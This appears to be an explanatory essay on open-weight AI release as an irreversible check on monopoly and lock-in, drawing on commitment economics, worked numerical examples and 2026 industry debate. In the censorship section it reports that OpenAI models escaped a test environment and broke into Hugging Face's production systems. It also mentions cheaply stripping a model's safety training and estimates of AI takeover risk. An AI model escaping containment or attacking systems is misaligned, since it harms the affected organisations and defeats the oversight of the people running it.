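# Open AI release as an irreversible commitment against monopoly and lock-in

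## What open release is and why its permanence is defended

Open release of an AI model means publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on. Meta released its Llama models this way, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 and OpenAI did with two gpt-oss models. The alternative is to keep the weights on the company's own servers and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI does with most of its models.

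A developer cannot take back an open release once other people hold copies. Critics consider this the main danger, because the developer may discover only after release that the model helps people break into computers or build weapons. Some defenders see the same permanence as a safeguard. If thousands of people hold the weights, no company or government can easily take away every copy, alter them all or keep the model for itself. Whether these defenders are right depends on three separate questions: whether the copies last, whether their holders can use them, and whether having them limits anyone's power.

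### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers that represent text, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs numbers that represent the likely next piece of text. The weights are the multipliers, and they are random before training. During training, a computer runs the function over an enormous amount of text, compares each prediction with what came next, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this many times. Training takes thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI, such as data-centre graphics processors) weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

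Inference is running the trained model on new input, with its weights fixed. Producing one answer costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, though the largest models still need expensive machines.

Training an AI model is very expensive, but the resulting file costs almost nothing to copy. Most of the dispute over open release comes from this difference.

### Hosted, open-weight and fully open models

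A hosted model's file never leaves the provider's machines. A user types a question into an app, or a program sends one through a programming interface, and the provider's servers run the model and return the answer. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the provider can therefore watch how people use the model, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, cut someone off, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model.

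An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Each copy can run on its holder's machine without contacting the developer, so the developer has no chance to intervene. Toh and Jain, who oppose open release of the most capable models, conclude that the developer loses all those ways to intervene, for every copy. The holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its refusals, compress it for cheaper hardware, connect it to other software and repost the result, and the developer may never hear of it.

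Developers keep some control after an open release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a developer and the sites that distribute its model can together stop further downloads, but they can't revoke existing copies, which holders can share directly with one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that taking a model off a hosting site hinders casual users much more than determined ones. Kapoor and colleagues also observe that many users run open-weight models on rented cloud machines or through specialist hosting companies. Those hosts know which models they serve and could help a developer police their use. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a host is therefore in much the same position as the customer of a closed one, except that they can move to another host, or to their own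 hardware if they have it.

People on all sides call models with published weights "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Stanley (2025), in *Open vs. Closed*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, suggests calling a model "fully open" only if outsiders have enough information to repeat the training and get roughly the same result.

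The stricter test matters for permanence. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building a fully open AI search system, describes an organisation that relies on another company's published weights. If the company stops publishing, the organisation can still use and further train the version it has, but it cannot rebuild the model with different data or a different design, because that requires materials the company never released. Permanence covers models whose weights are already public and does not guarantee future releases.

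### The argument in four steps

The case for permanence as a safeguard runs as follows.

1. Copies last. Once enough people have downloaded the weights, no one can recall or destroy them all.
2. Holders can use them. They have, or can get, the hardware and skill to run the model on work that matters to them.
3. Usable copies give people an alternative to any would-be monopolist, who then has less power to set terms.
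4. Because release cannot be undone, this protection survives a change of mind, of owner or of government.

The last step separates this argument from ordinary praise of competition. A provider of hosted models may sincerely promise never to cut anyone off, but it still can, and so can whoever controls the company later, whether a new chief executive, a buyer or an official with a court order. Publishing a model's weights removes that power, but only for that model.

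Each step in the argument needs its own evidence. Takedowns and bans show whether copies last, and hardware costs bear on whether people can use them. Testing the claim about monopoly requires looking at prices, market shares, earlier open technologies, and the capability gap between the best open-weight and closed models. Two things bear on the claim that protection lasts even if the developer changes its mind. One is the theory of commitment, which covers how giving up one's own later options changes what others can expect. The other is the conduct of developers who publish one model and withhold the next. Evidence against one step can leave another intact, since a copy may survive for decades on a disk whose owner can't afford to run it.

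Critics mostly accept that no one can take back a released model, and they object because this applies to criminals as well as dissidents. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that capable open-weight models become harder to control because no one can revoke or update the weights after release. Safeguards built into the model don't help much. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing.

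It is less clear how much harm this adds. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, from scams to biological weapons, and found that most studies had not established how much open models add to what people can already do with closed models or a web search. AI systems have since become far better at hacking, so that finding is less reassuring now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes a problem with judging each release by the risk it adds, since a series of acceptably small increases can add up to a large one.

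The disagreement is therefore about whether to worry more about a bad actor who has a copy of the model or one who controls access to it. The answer also depends on how capable the model is. Toh and Jain would leave the weights of less capable systems open, because the harm anyone can do with them is limited.

### Confiscation, censorship and monopoly

Defenders of open weights tend to speak of "control" or "centralisation" in general, but they have at least three threats in mind. A lasting copy of the weights protects against some of these better than others.

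Confiscation is the loss of a model that someone relies on. A company can cause this by closing an account or retiring a version. Kapoor and colleagues note that retiring closed models has already damaged science, since researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists. A government can cause it by ordering a provider to stop. Having a copy of the model is a direct remedy. The authorities can still seize computers that hold copies, but they have to find each one, whereas they can shut off a hosted model with one order to one firm.

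With censorship, people keep their access, but someone else decides what they get from it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski gives the example of an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic reversed course after researchers complained. A plainer case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing open-weight models. Axios reports that commercial closed models refused, on security grounds, to analyse the logs of the attack, so Hugging Face did the work with open models on its own machines. Supporters of open release can point out that nobody could switch off the models that helped, while critics can cite the attack as evidence of what capable models can do outside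 anyone's control.

States censor too, and a permanent copy of a model keeps its developer's omissions. Stanley recalls that users found DeepSeek's models suppressing subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because the weights were public, the search company Perplexity could retrain R1 to remove the censorship. Stanley doubts that such repairs are always thorough, especially if a developer removed the unwelcome material from the training data. Outsiders can see what the developer left out only if the model is fully open.

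Monopoly is the hardest of the three to prevent with a copy of released weights. A monopolist controls so much of the supply of AI capability that other people have to accept its terms. Older weights restrain such a firm only while they remain a tolerable substitute for its newest model. They restrain it less if it is also one of the few firms that own the machines needed to run any model, which is the objection from computing power.

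How much protection an open release gives also depends on who is making the threat. A company can control its own servers and contracts, and can sue people who break its licence. A state can make possession a crime, block download sites and control chip imports. It can also download the same weights as its citizens, and it usually has more hardware to run them on. So a release that frees a business from its supplier may do little to protect a citizen from the police. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay that is neutral on the overall question, grants that open weights are the only AI a user can truly own, but forecasts that governments will ban them anyway after the first serious disaster. Such a ban would leave the files on people's disks but drive much of their open use into hiding.

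### Who makes the argument, and in what form

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) presents an early version of this argument. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, wrote it in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He argued that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no one can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would therefore have to keep the public away from the model itself and offer them only a narrow service. People inside the companies would keep the full model, and they could study it, retrain it and use it to build the next one faster. Everyone else would fall further behind, and a company could shape beliefs and censor at will if people got their information through its secret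 model. Howard feared that this division might be impossible to reverse.

Howard's worry about monopoly is in tension with his claim that weights are so easy to copy that trying to contain them is pointless. If he was right about copying, a monopoly built on secret weights should not last, because the weights would leak. His answer was that leaked weights would reach thieves, the very rich and their friends, and the public last. Secrecy has held better than he expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. That weakens his claim that control is futile and makes his worry about concentration more serious. He also urged regulators to choose policies that keep future options open. A critic can use the same advice against open release, since publishing a dangerous model closes off an option as surely as any law.

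In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a business case for open release in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1. He wrote that organisations do not want to depend on a model whose provider can change it, rewrite the terms or stop serving them, and he drew on Meta's own frustration at building apps under Apple's rules. He also argued that open release would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies.

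Two years later, much of the industry signed a similar statement, the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia published it on July 24, 2026, with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. According to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the letter appeared during a debate in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, eight days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a very capable one, Kimi K3. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories on August 2, and Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 a day later. The signatories have a stake in the matter, and Axios notes that a chipmaker such as Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips to run.

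The letter's signatories make two claims about lock-in, a position that has become very hard to reverse. They say that customers who use open weights need not fear being tied to a single provider or losing what they have built. They also say that relying on a small number of closed models would leave critical technology in few hands and create single points of failure for society. The signatories treat irreversibility as a cost, and list it among the "real and distinct risks": "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control". They add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, and reply that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. This reply supports access to the weights, but it would work equally well if someone could recall them in an emergency. The letter therefore supports the claim that usable copies weaken monopolists,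 but the signatories don't argue in it that permanence is valuable. They also ask the government to widen access to computing power, which suggests that they don't think weights are enough.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Willison reports that three days after the letter, the company published its own position, in which Amodei repeated his warnings about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

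Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on Meta's site on August 10, 2026, is the broadest statement of the case against concentrated power. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and concludes that safety comes from a balance of power among many people with many AI systems. The danger he describes is that a small number of individuals, businesses or governments, or an AI itself, could be alone in holding the most capable systems. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others raise.

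Very little of this depends on open weights. Most of the distribution Zuckerberg has in mind would come from a service that Meta runs, with free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. Meta could change or end that service, as any host could. He does call open source a force against centralisation, and he promises that Meta will resume releasing some open models. But he also relies on the authorities having more computing power than wrongdoers, and in some cases better models too, so the balance he describes is deliberately unequal and depends in good part on who owns the machines.

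Alex Gladstein, the chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, makes the argument most concretely in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), published in the Journal of Democracy in November. He asks readers to picture a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI system's help. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read what she writes, a government can demand it, and a spy or a disloyal employee can steal it. She may not even get an account, since hosted models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank. She avoids these problems by running an open-weight model on her own laptop.

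Her main danger is surveillance, and running the model locally protects her from it. Running the same weights on a rented server would leave her exposed to the server's owner. Permanence helps her in another way, because nobody can later withdraw her copy. Gladstein goes too far when he says that no one can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face. A government can block the site, and by his own account Nvidia has acquired the company, so a major source of new copies now belongs to the leading seller of chips. His evidence is two years of helping activists from Serbia, Afghanistan, Venezuela and elsewhere to work with AI, but he does not say how many of them run models on their own machines. He acknowledges that a model small enough for a phone is not yet powerful enough to run the personal agents that activists need.

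## The theory of release as commitment and as insurance

Keeping one's options open is usually an advantage, so defenders of permanent release have to explain how anyone gains when a developer can no longer change its mind. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling worked out when this can happen. He studied negotiations in which more for one side means less for the other.

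One of his examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and hopes to get it for $16,000. Announcing that he will pay no more achieves little, since the seller knows that he would. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays over $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The commitment works only if the buyer can't undo it and the seller knows this.

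Schelling also found the weak point of such bets, which is that the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. If the buyer had bet with many people, finding and paying all of them might cost too much. Publishing weights is unusually hard to undo for a similar reason, because a developer that regretted the release would have to find everyone with a copy and persuade each of them to delete it. Anybody can also check that the file is public.

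A promise of continued hosted access is more like the bet with one person. The provider can break its contract and pay damages, or wait for the contract to expire. It can also stake its reputation, but Schelling pointed out that this works only if outsiders can see both the promise and whether it was kept. Customers would notice a closed account, but they might never notice if the provider quietly made the model worse.

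People who can't give way are also harder to put under pressure. Schelling mentions police officers who carry numbered tickets they can't erase and write down a car's licence number before speaking to the driver, so the driver gains nothing by threatening them. Likewise, an official has no reason to threaten a developer into recalling released weights, because the developer can't recall them. The official can still threaten the developer over its next model, and can take action against the people who hold copies of this one.

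Tying one's own hands pays only if somebody else acts differently as a result. Customers may do so, and so may rivals.

### Reassuring customers with a second supplier

A firm may struggle to sell a new product if customers must spend a lot before they can use it. Suppose the product is worth $100 to each customer, who must first spend $60 on equipment and training. After that, the customer will pay up to $100 for the product, and a firm without rivals will charge it. Customers who foresee this expect to lose $60, so they don't invest. The firm could promise a price of $30, but it would earn more by breaking the promise once customers had invested.

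Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, showed that a monopolist in this position can earn more by committing to face competition once customers have adopted the product, which it can do by licensing a second supplier. If competition keeps the price near $30, each customer comes out $10 ahead and adopts the product, and the firm makes some money instead of none. The result holds when setup costs are large. When they are small, an introductory discount can cover them, so the monopolist can typically do as well without any commitment. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, list such introductory offers among the ways firms compete for customers they can later charge more.

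A company that builds on an AI model may spend months testing it, retraining it on its own data and connecting it to other software. If only the developer can run the model, the developer can then raise the price. Making the weights public lets any hosting firm act as a second supplier, and the developer can't undo this later.

An open release reassures customers only if switching would be expensive for them. A company that can swap one hosted model for another in an afternoon has little need for that reassurance. The theory also explains release as a way to make money, and this makes it a poor guarantee about later models, because a developer has the most reason to reassure customers before they adopt its product and the least once they depend on it.

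### Publishing something so that nobody can own it

A company may also publish something to keep a rival from controlling it. Merges (2004) calls this a property-preempting investment in *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain*. The company pays to create something valuable and gives up exclusive rights to it, because it would lose more if someone else held them. Drug companies did this with genetic data that other firms hoped to patent.

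The closest parallel to AI in Merges' essay is IBM's billion-dollar investment in Linux, the free operating system, in 2001. IBM sold hardware, consulting and other software, all of which needed an operating system, and Microsoft controlled the dominant one for personal computers. IBM had tried to sell its own system, but customers who adopted it would have become dependent on IBM instead of Microsoft. The Linux licence removed that worry because it prevented any contributor, including IBM, from taking exclusive control. Merges describes this as a credible commitment. Zuckerberg's complaint about building apps under Apple's rules suggests a similar motive at Meta.

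Publishing a model's weights does much less to prevent monopoly than publishing a gene sequence does. Nobody can patent a sequence once it is public, and it doesn't go out of date. Public weights stop anyone from monopolising that model, but any company can still train a better one, perhaps with the public model's help, and keep it private. The Linux licence restricts what people can do with modified versions, whereas DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone build a closed product on it. Merges himself doesn't expect private investments of this kind to offset every excess of intellectual property law.

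### What a release binds

An open release binds the developer only for models whose weights are already public. It doesn't cover future models. A company that has published five models can keep the sixth closed without breaking any promise, leaving its users with five ageing models. A contract for hosted access is easier to break but may cover more, since it can include later versions.

A released model is therefore a kind of insurance against lock-in, though it becomes less useful over time. Holders of the weights can fall back on them if the providers of the best models raise prices, cut people off or come under hostile control. The best open models already trail the best closed ones by some months, and each falls further behind as new models appear. This hardly matters for uses such as translating letters, since a model that does this well in 2026 will do it just as well in 2030. But an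 old copy will be much less useful to a company whose competitors all use the newest model.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the considerations fit together.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of lock-in (p), which would cost society 1,000 units (L). If a released model were still as good as the best one available, it would prevent 20% of that loss (r), compared with hosted access that someone could withdraw. By the time lock-in threatens, however, the model has kept only half of its relative value (v). The expected benefit of release is

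p × L × r × v = 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 10 units.

Suppose also that release adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophic misuse that nobody can undo (q), and that this would cost 300 units (M). The expected cost is 0.02 × 300 = 6 units. Leaving aside everyday benefits such as cheaper software and everyday harms such as fraud, release is worth it when

p × L × r × v > q × M.

With these inputs, release is worth it by 4 units. The table shows how far each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, to reverse this result.

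| Input | Assumed value | Release stops being worth it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lock-in (p) | 10% | below 6% |
| Cost of lock-in (L) | 1,000 | below 600 |
| Share of the loss that a current model would prevent (r) | 20% | below 12% |
| Relative value left when lock-in threatens (v) | 50% | below 30% |
| Added chance of irreversible misuse (q) | 2 points | above 3.3 points |
| Cost of that misuse (M) | 300 | above 500 |

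Because the inputs multiply, a 40% fall in any of the first four reverses the answer, as does a rise of two-thirds in either of the last two. Only v, the model's relative value, is sure to fall as the model ages. If it halves every year, it drops to 30% after about 21 months, so release is worth it only if lock-in threatens within that time. If it halves every six months, the limit is about ten months.

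New releases restore the protection, but each may add its own risk of misuse. Suppose a new model provides 20 units of protection, which halves every year, and each release adds 6 units of expected harm from misuse. If lock-in threatens two years from now, a model released today would provide 5 units of protection by then, for a net loss of 1. A new model released a year from now would provide 10, for a net gain of 4. Releasing both would add 12 units of harm and still provide only 10 of protection, because the newer model makes the older one redundant. Regular releases can therefore do more harm than good even when one well-timed release would be worthwhile, and nobody knows in advance when lock-in will threaten.

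As a released model ages, it may also lose much of its protective value while some of its danger remains. To escape a monopolist, people need a model that is good compared with the monopolist's, whereas a model good enough for making a known virus stays good enough. Hacking falls between these cases because defenders patch their software.

### The case for waiting

Schelling's buyer gains from an irreversible act because the seller responds to it. Environmental economists have studied irreversible acts that provoke no such response, and they advise moving slowly. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows what it will be worth. If planners preserve it, they can still build if they later learn that it has little value, but if they build, they can't get it back if they learn that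 it was precious. Preserving it therefore has extra value, because it lets planners use what they learn. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information that comes from delaying an irreversible commitment.

A developer can delay publishing a model but can't withdraw it afterwards. In the worked example, suppose the two-point misuse risk is the average of a 90% chance that the model adds no risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance that it adds 20 percentage points, and that six months of testing would show which is true. Releasing the model now is still worth 4 units. Waiting, and then releasing it only if testing shows no added risk, avoids all the expected harm from misuse. If a fifth of the danger of lock-in falls within those six months, waiting reduces the value of the protection from 10 units to 8. The developer has a 90% chance of being able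 to release the model, so waiting is worth 7.2 units. Immediate release is better only if more than about 56% of the danger falls within the testing period.

This depends on the tests revealing something. If they don't, waiting six months loses protection and teaches nobody anything. Fisher and Hanemann note in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher's result also assumes the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. But some knowledge about a model may come only from its release, when outsiders try things the developer's staff never thought of. Developers can reduce that problem by publishing a smaller or older model first.

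Withholding a model can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs only one way and any loss is in some sense irreversible. Lock-in is irreversible in a much stronger sense. Delay keeps both options open only as long as the developer remains free to publish, and a new owner might shelve the model or a government might forbid its release. The developer holds the option to wait, while the people whom release would protect have no say in whether release stays possible. These risks are a good reason to distrust indefinite delay, but a weak reason to refuse six months of tests unless lock-in is close.

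### Biological weapons and larger risks

Some supporters of open weights accept much of this. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, concedes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release. He would let a government block a release only if it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had made catastrophic harm that much easier, but he expected that one eventually would.

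Amodei also wants developers to learn about the risks before they act. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he calls open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities a public good, and asks for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help people quickly make pandemic viruses from widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up covid vaccines, as an example. He considers the matter unsettled, and says tests should establish how much risk open models add and whether new training methods can reduce it.

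Amodei's greatest fear is a kind of lock-in in which an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks open release is irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. He would rely instead on keeping advanced chips out of China. In terms of the worked example, he believes that L is enormous but that release barely reduces it, so r is close to zero. Anthropic would benefit from limits on open rivals, though Amodei denies that this is his aim.

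In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt narrowly favors release, even though he thinks the biological danger is very high. He wrote the essay in 2025, soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models with that ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had it. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. He estimates that covid killed about 30 million people and that the open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. A 0.1% increase would give only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would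 take an increase of about 0.33%, or some contribution from worse disasters. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent.

Greenblatt puts the cost at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary economic benefits could match it. The deciding factor for him is the risk of an AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30%. He expects about 20% of people, or some 1.6 billion at today's population, to die from takeover and other such causes. On those figures, open models would make up for a year's 100,000 deaths if they reduced the expected 1.6 billion by one part in 16,000. He thinks they probably reduce it by more than that, because researchers outside the companies can study the weights directly and the public sees what AI can do.

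He would not campaign for such releases, which he describes as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. The argument therefore applies only to a limited range of capability, which a newer open model may exceed.

The benefit to safety research is open to question. One commenter on the essay found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's large models, since they mostly worked with much smaller ones. Developers could publish those and keep the largest back. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use a mid-sized Llama model and would probably move to somewhat bigger ones, but agreed that the benefit was uncertain. He also says it would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access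 to closed models. Very little of his case concerns monopoly, and none of it requires permanent copies, because researchers would learn just as much from weights that someone could recall in an emergency.

### Whom withholding delays

Waiting is less useful if dangerous people get the capability anyway. They might steal the weights, use a foreign model or train their own on a hosted model's answers (distillation). In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this problem mathematically with three groups besides the developer. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes when a company withholds a model. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software, are numerous and scattered, and many have little money.

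The developer can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish it with default safeguards, or publish it with minimal restrictions. Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random wait, which in Commey's baseline averages about 1.05 years for the adversaries and 1.43 years for the defenders.

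Commey then adds up the time that each group spends with the capability, giving less weight to later years. If λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes (one divided by its average wait in years) and ρ is the yearly discount rate, the total is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

A group with access from the start would have 1/ρ, so restriction leaves it with λ/(λ + ρ) of that amount. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the adversaries keep 73% of what immediate release would give them and the defenders keep 67%. Restriction hurts the defenders more because they are slower to find substitutes. Commey proves that, in general, restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

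This doesn't settle whether to release, because opportunistic attackers have few substitutes and release gives them nearly the whole capability. Commey also subtracts a one-off irreversibility penalty for losses that arise because nobody can recall the copies. The penalty is 0.38 for weights with safeguards, 0.52 for weights with minimal restrictions, and zero for controlled access. On these assumptions, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years, which scores −1.067. Immediate release with safeguards scores −1.112, controlled access −1.459, and minimally restricted release −1.955.

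The baseline assigns controlled access a penalty of zero, which leaves out the main argument for permanence. Commey acknowledges that a controlled system can also cause lasting losses, through a break-in at the provider, a failure that hits all its customers at once, or political capture. If controlled access carried the same penalty of 0.38 as safeguarded release, its score would fall to −1.839. The head start, which keeps the model under control for 1.72 years before publication, would take about 45% of that penalty under Commey's formula. Its score would fall to −1.239, below immediate release with safeguards. A penalty of about 0.10 would be enough to put immediate release ahead of a head start that long, though a shorter one might still do slightly better.

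Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 25.8% of combinations where its own lasting losses were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 12.7% where they were in the highest quarter. The severity of opportunistic misuse mattered more, as controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations where such misuse was mildest and 38.2% where it was most severe.

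These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on ranges that Commey chose to illustrate the mechanisms. Widening those ranges raised the share for controlled access to 32.3%. The exercise therefore shows that counting political capture weakens the case for control, but not how likely capture is or how much harm it would do. Commey also assumes that a model released immediately yields the same benefits every year as it ages, which overstates its value as insurance, though the steep discount rate partly offsets this.

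### Openness, monopoly and the power to pause

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness would bring developers closer together in capability, making it less likely that any one of them would pull far enough ahead to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. More people's preferences would then influence the future. He was writing mainly about publishing code and scientific ideas, which help people build the next model, whereas releasing weights gives them a finished one.

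The same closeness makes it harder for anyone to stop. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If it has a comfortable lead, it can take that time. If many rivals are close behind, at least one of them will probably go ahead without the safety work, and the careful developer loses its influence by waiting. It also can't adopt safety measures that make its system slower without losing ground. Openness can thus prevent a monopoly, but by keeping rivals close it can also remove the option to wait and learn.

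Bostrom also doubted that many competing AI systems would restrain one another. Developers who share the same code may produce systems with the same flaw. If some technology makes attack much easier than defence, a world with more independent actors is more likely to contain one who attacks.

Openness also does not remove every advantage. When everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mostly from computing power and data. Influence would then depend more on existing wealth and political power, since rich companies and governments can buy or control computers. If computing power were plentiful and only one last insight were missing, openness could help a small group take control, because the group could add that insight to everyone else's published work. Bostrom thought one company was less likely to gain such an advantage by controlling most of the world's computing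 power than by making a decisive breakthrough in secret. He made that judgement in 2017, when training a leading model cost far less than it does now.

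## The objection that open models shift power to the owners of chips

Bostrom's point about computing power has become the main economic objection to open release as a safeguard. Publishing weights makes one input to AI free, but running the model still takes computing power, and training a better one takes far more. If a few companies own most of that computing power, people who download a model can keep it permanently but need those companies' machines to use it.

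The objection starts from the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably when trained with more computing power and data. Whoever has the most chips can therefore train the best model. They can also get more out of a model everybody has by running more copies or letting each copy work longer on a problem. For example, a company with enough chips to run 100,000 copies of an open model could use them as something like a workforce, rather than as the single assistant available to a person who can run only one copy.

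David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a version of this argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They examined the inputs to large AI systems, including data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power. They argued that openness can let people inspect, reuse and build on a system, but doesn't by itself weaken the companies that control the other inputs. They also warned that companies use talk of openness to resist regulation. Critics call this "open washing", and *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reports their view that it entrenches the leading AI firms.

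Free weights help people who build products on models much more than they help people who want to train a rival model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. All of them build on weights that one company paid to train. A country could have thousands of competing AI products and still depend on two or three developers for the underlying models.

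### Who earns the money when weights are free

Economists call two goods complements when people use them together, as with chips and model weights. If one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises, and if that other good is scarce, whoever controls it can take much of the gain.

Suppose that checking a contract with AI is worth $10 to a customer and costs $3 in computing. (All figures here are invented.) That leaves $7 for the customer, the model's owner and the chip owners to divide. Assume that a seller without rivals can charge the full value, that competing sellers charge only their costs, and that a lone model owner and a lone chip owner split the $7 evenly.

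| Weights | Chips | Customer pays | Model owner's profit | Chip owners' profit | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | Competing sellers | $10 | $7 | $0 | $0 |
| Free | Competing sellers | $3 | $0 | $0 | $7 |
| One owner | One owner | $10 | $3.50 | $3.50 | $0 |
| Free | One owner | $10 | $0 | $7 | $0 |

Publishing the weights saves the customer $7 if chip sellers compete, but if one company controls the chips, the customer saves nothing and the chip owner's profit doubles. This gives chip sellers a reason to support free models, and Lichtenberg reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the open-weights letter. Cloud companies have a similar reason. Xu and colleagues note that Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights and also charges businesses to run the models on its cloud.

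Chip owners can also earn high profits without a monopoly if chips are in short supply. Suppose customers want 100 jobs worth $10 each and 100 worth $6 each, each job costs $3 to run, and there are only enough chips for 120 jobs. The price settles at $6, so chip owners make $3 per job, even if many of them compete. Free weights can make a shortage worse by attracting more users. But high profits encourage companies to build more capacity, and with enough for well over 200 jobs, the price would fall back towards $3. A shortage is therefore less likely to give anyone lasting power than a monopoly on making the chips.

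The open model is usually worse than the best closed one. Suppose the job is worth only $8 when the open model does it, and chip sellers compete. A customer can then gain $5 by using the open model, so the closed model's developer can charge no more than $5, of which $2 is profit. The open model has cut that developer's profit from $7 to $2, even if every customer keeps using the closed model. If one company has a monopoly on chips, the customer again gains nothing.

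### Amodei's post and the replies to it

The objection became a public argument in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). Baker then argued that if AI is dangerous, society can either concentrate it among a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible.

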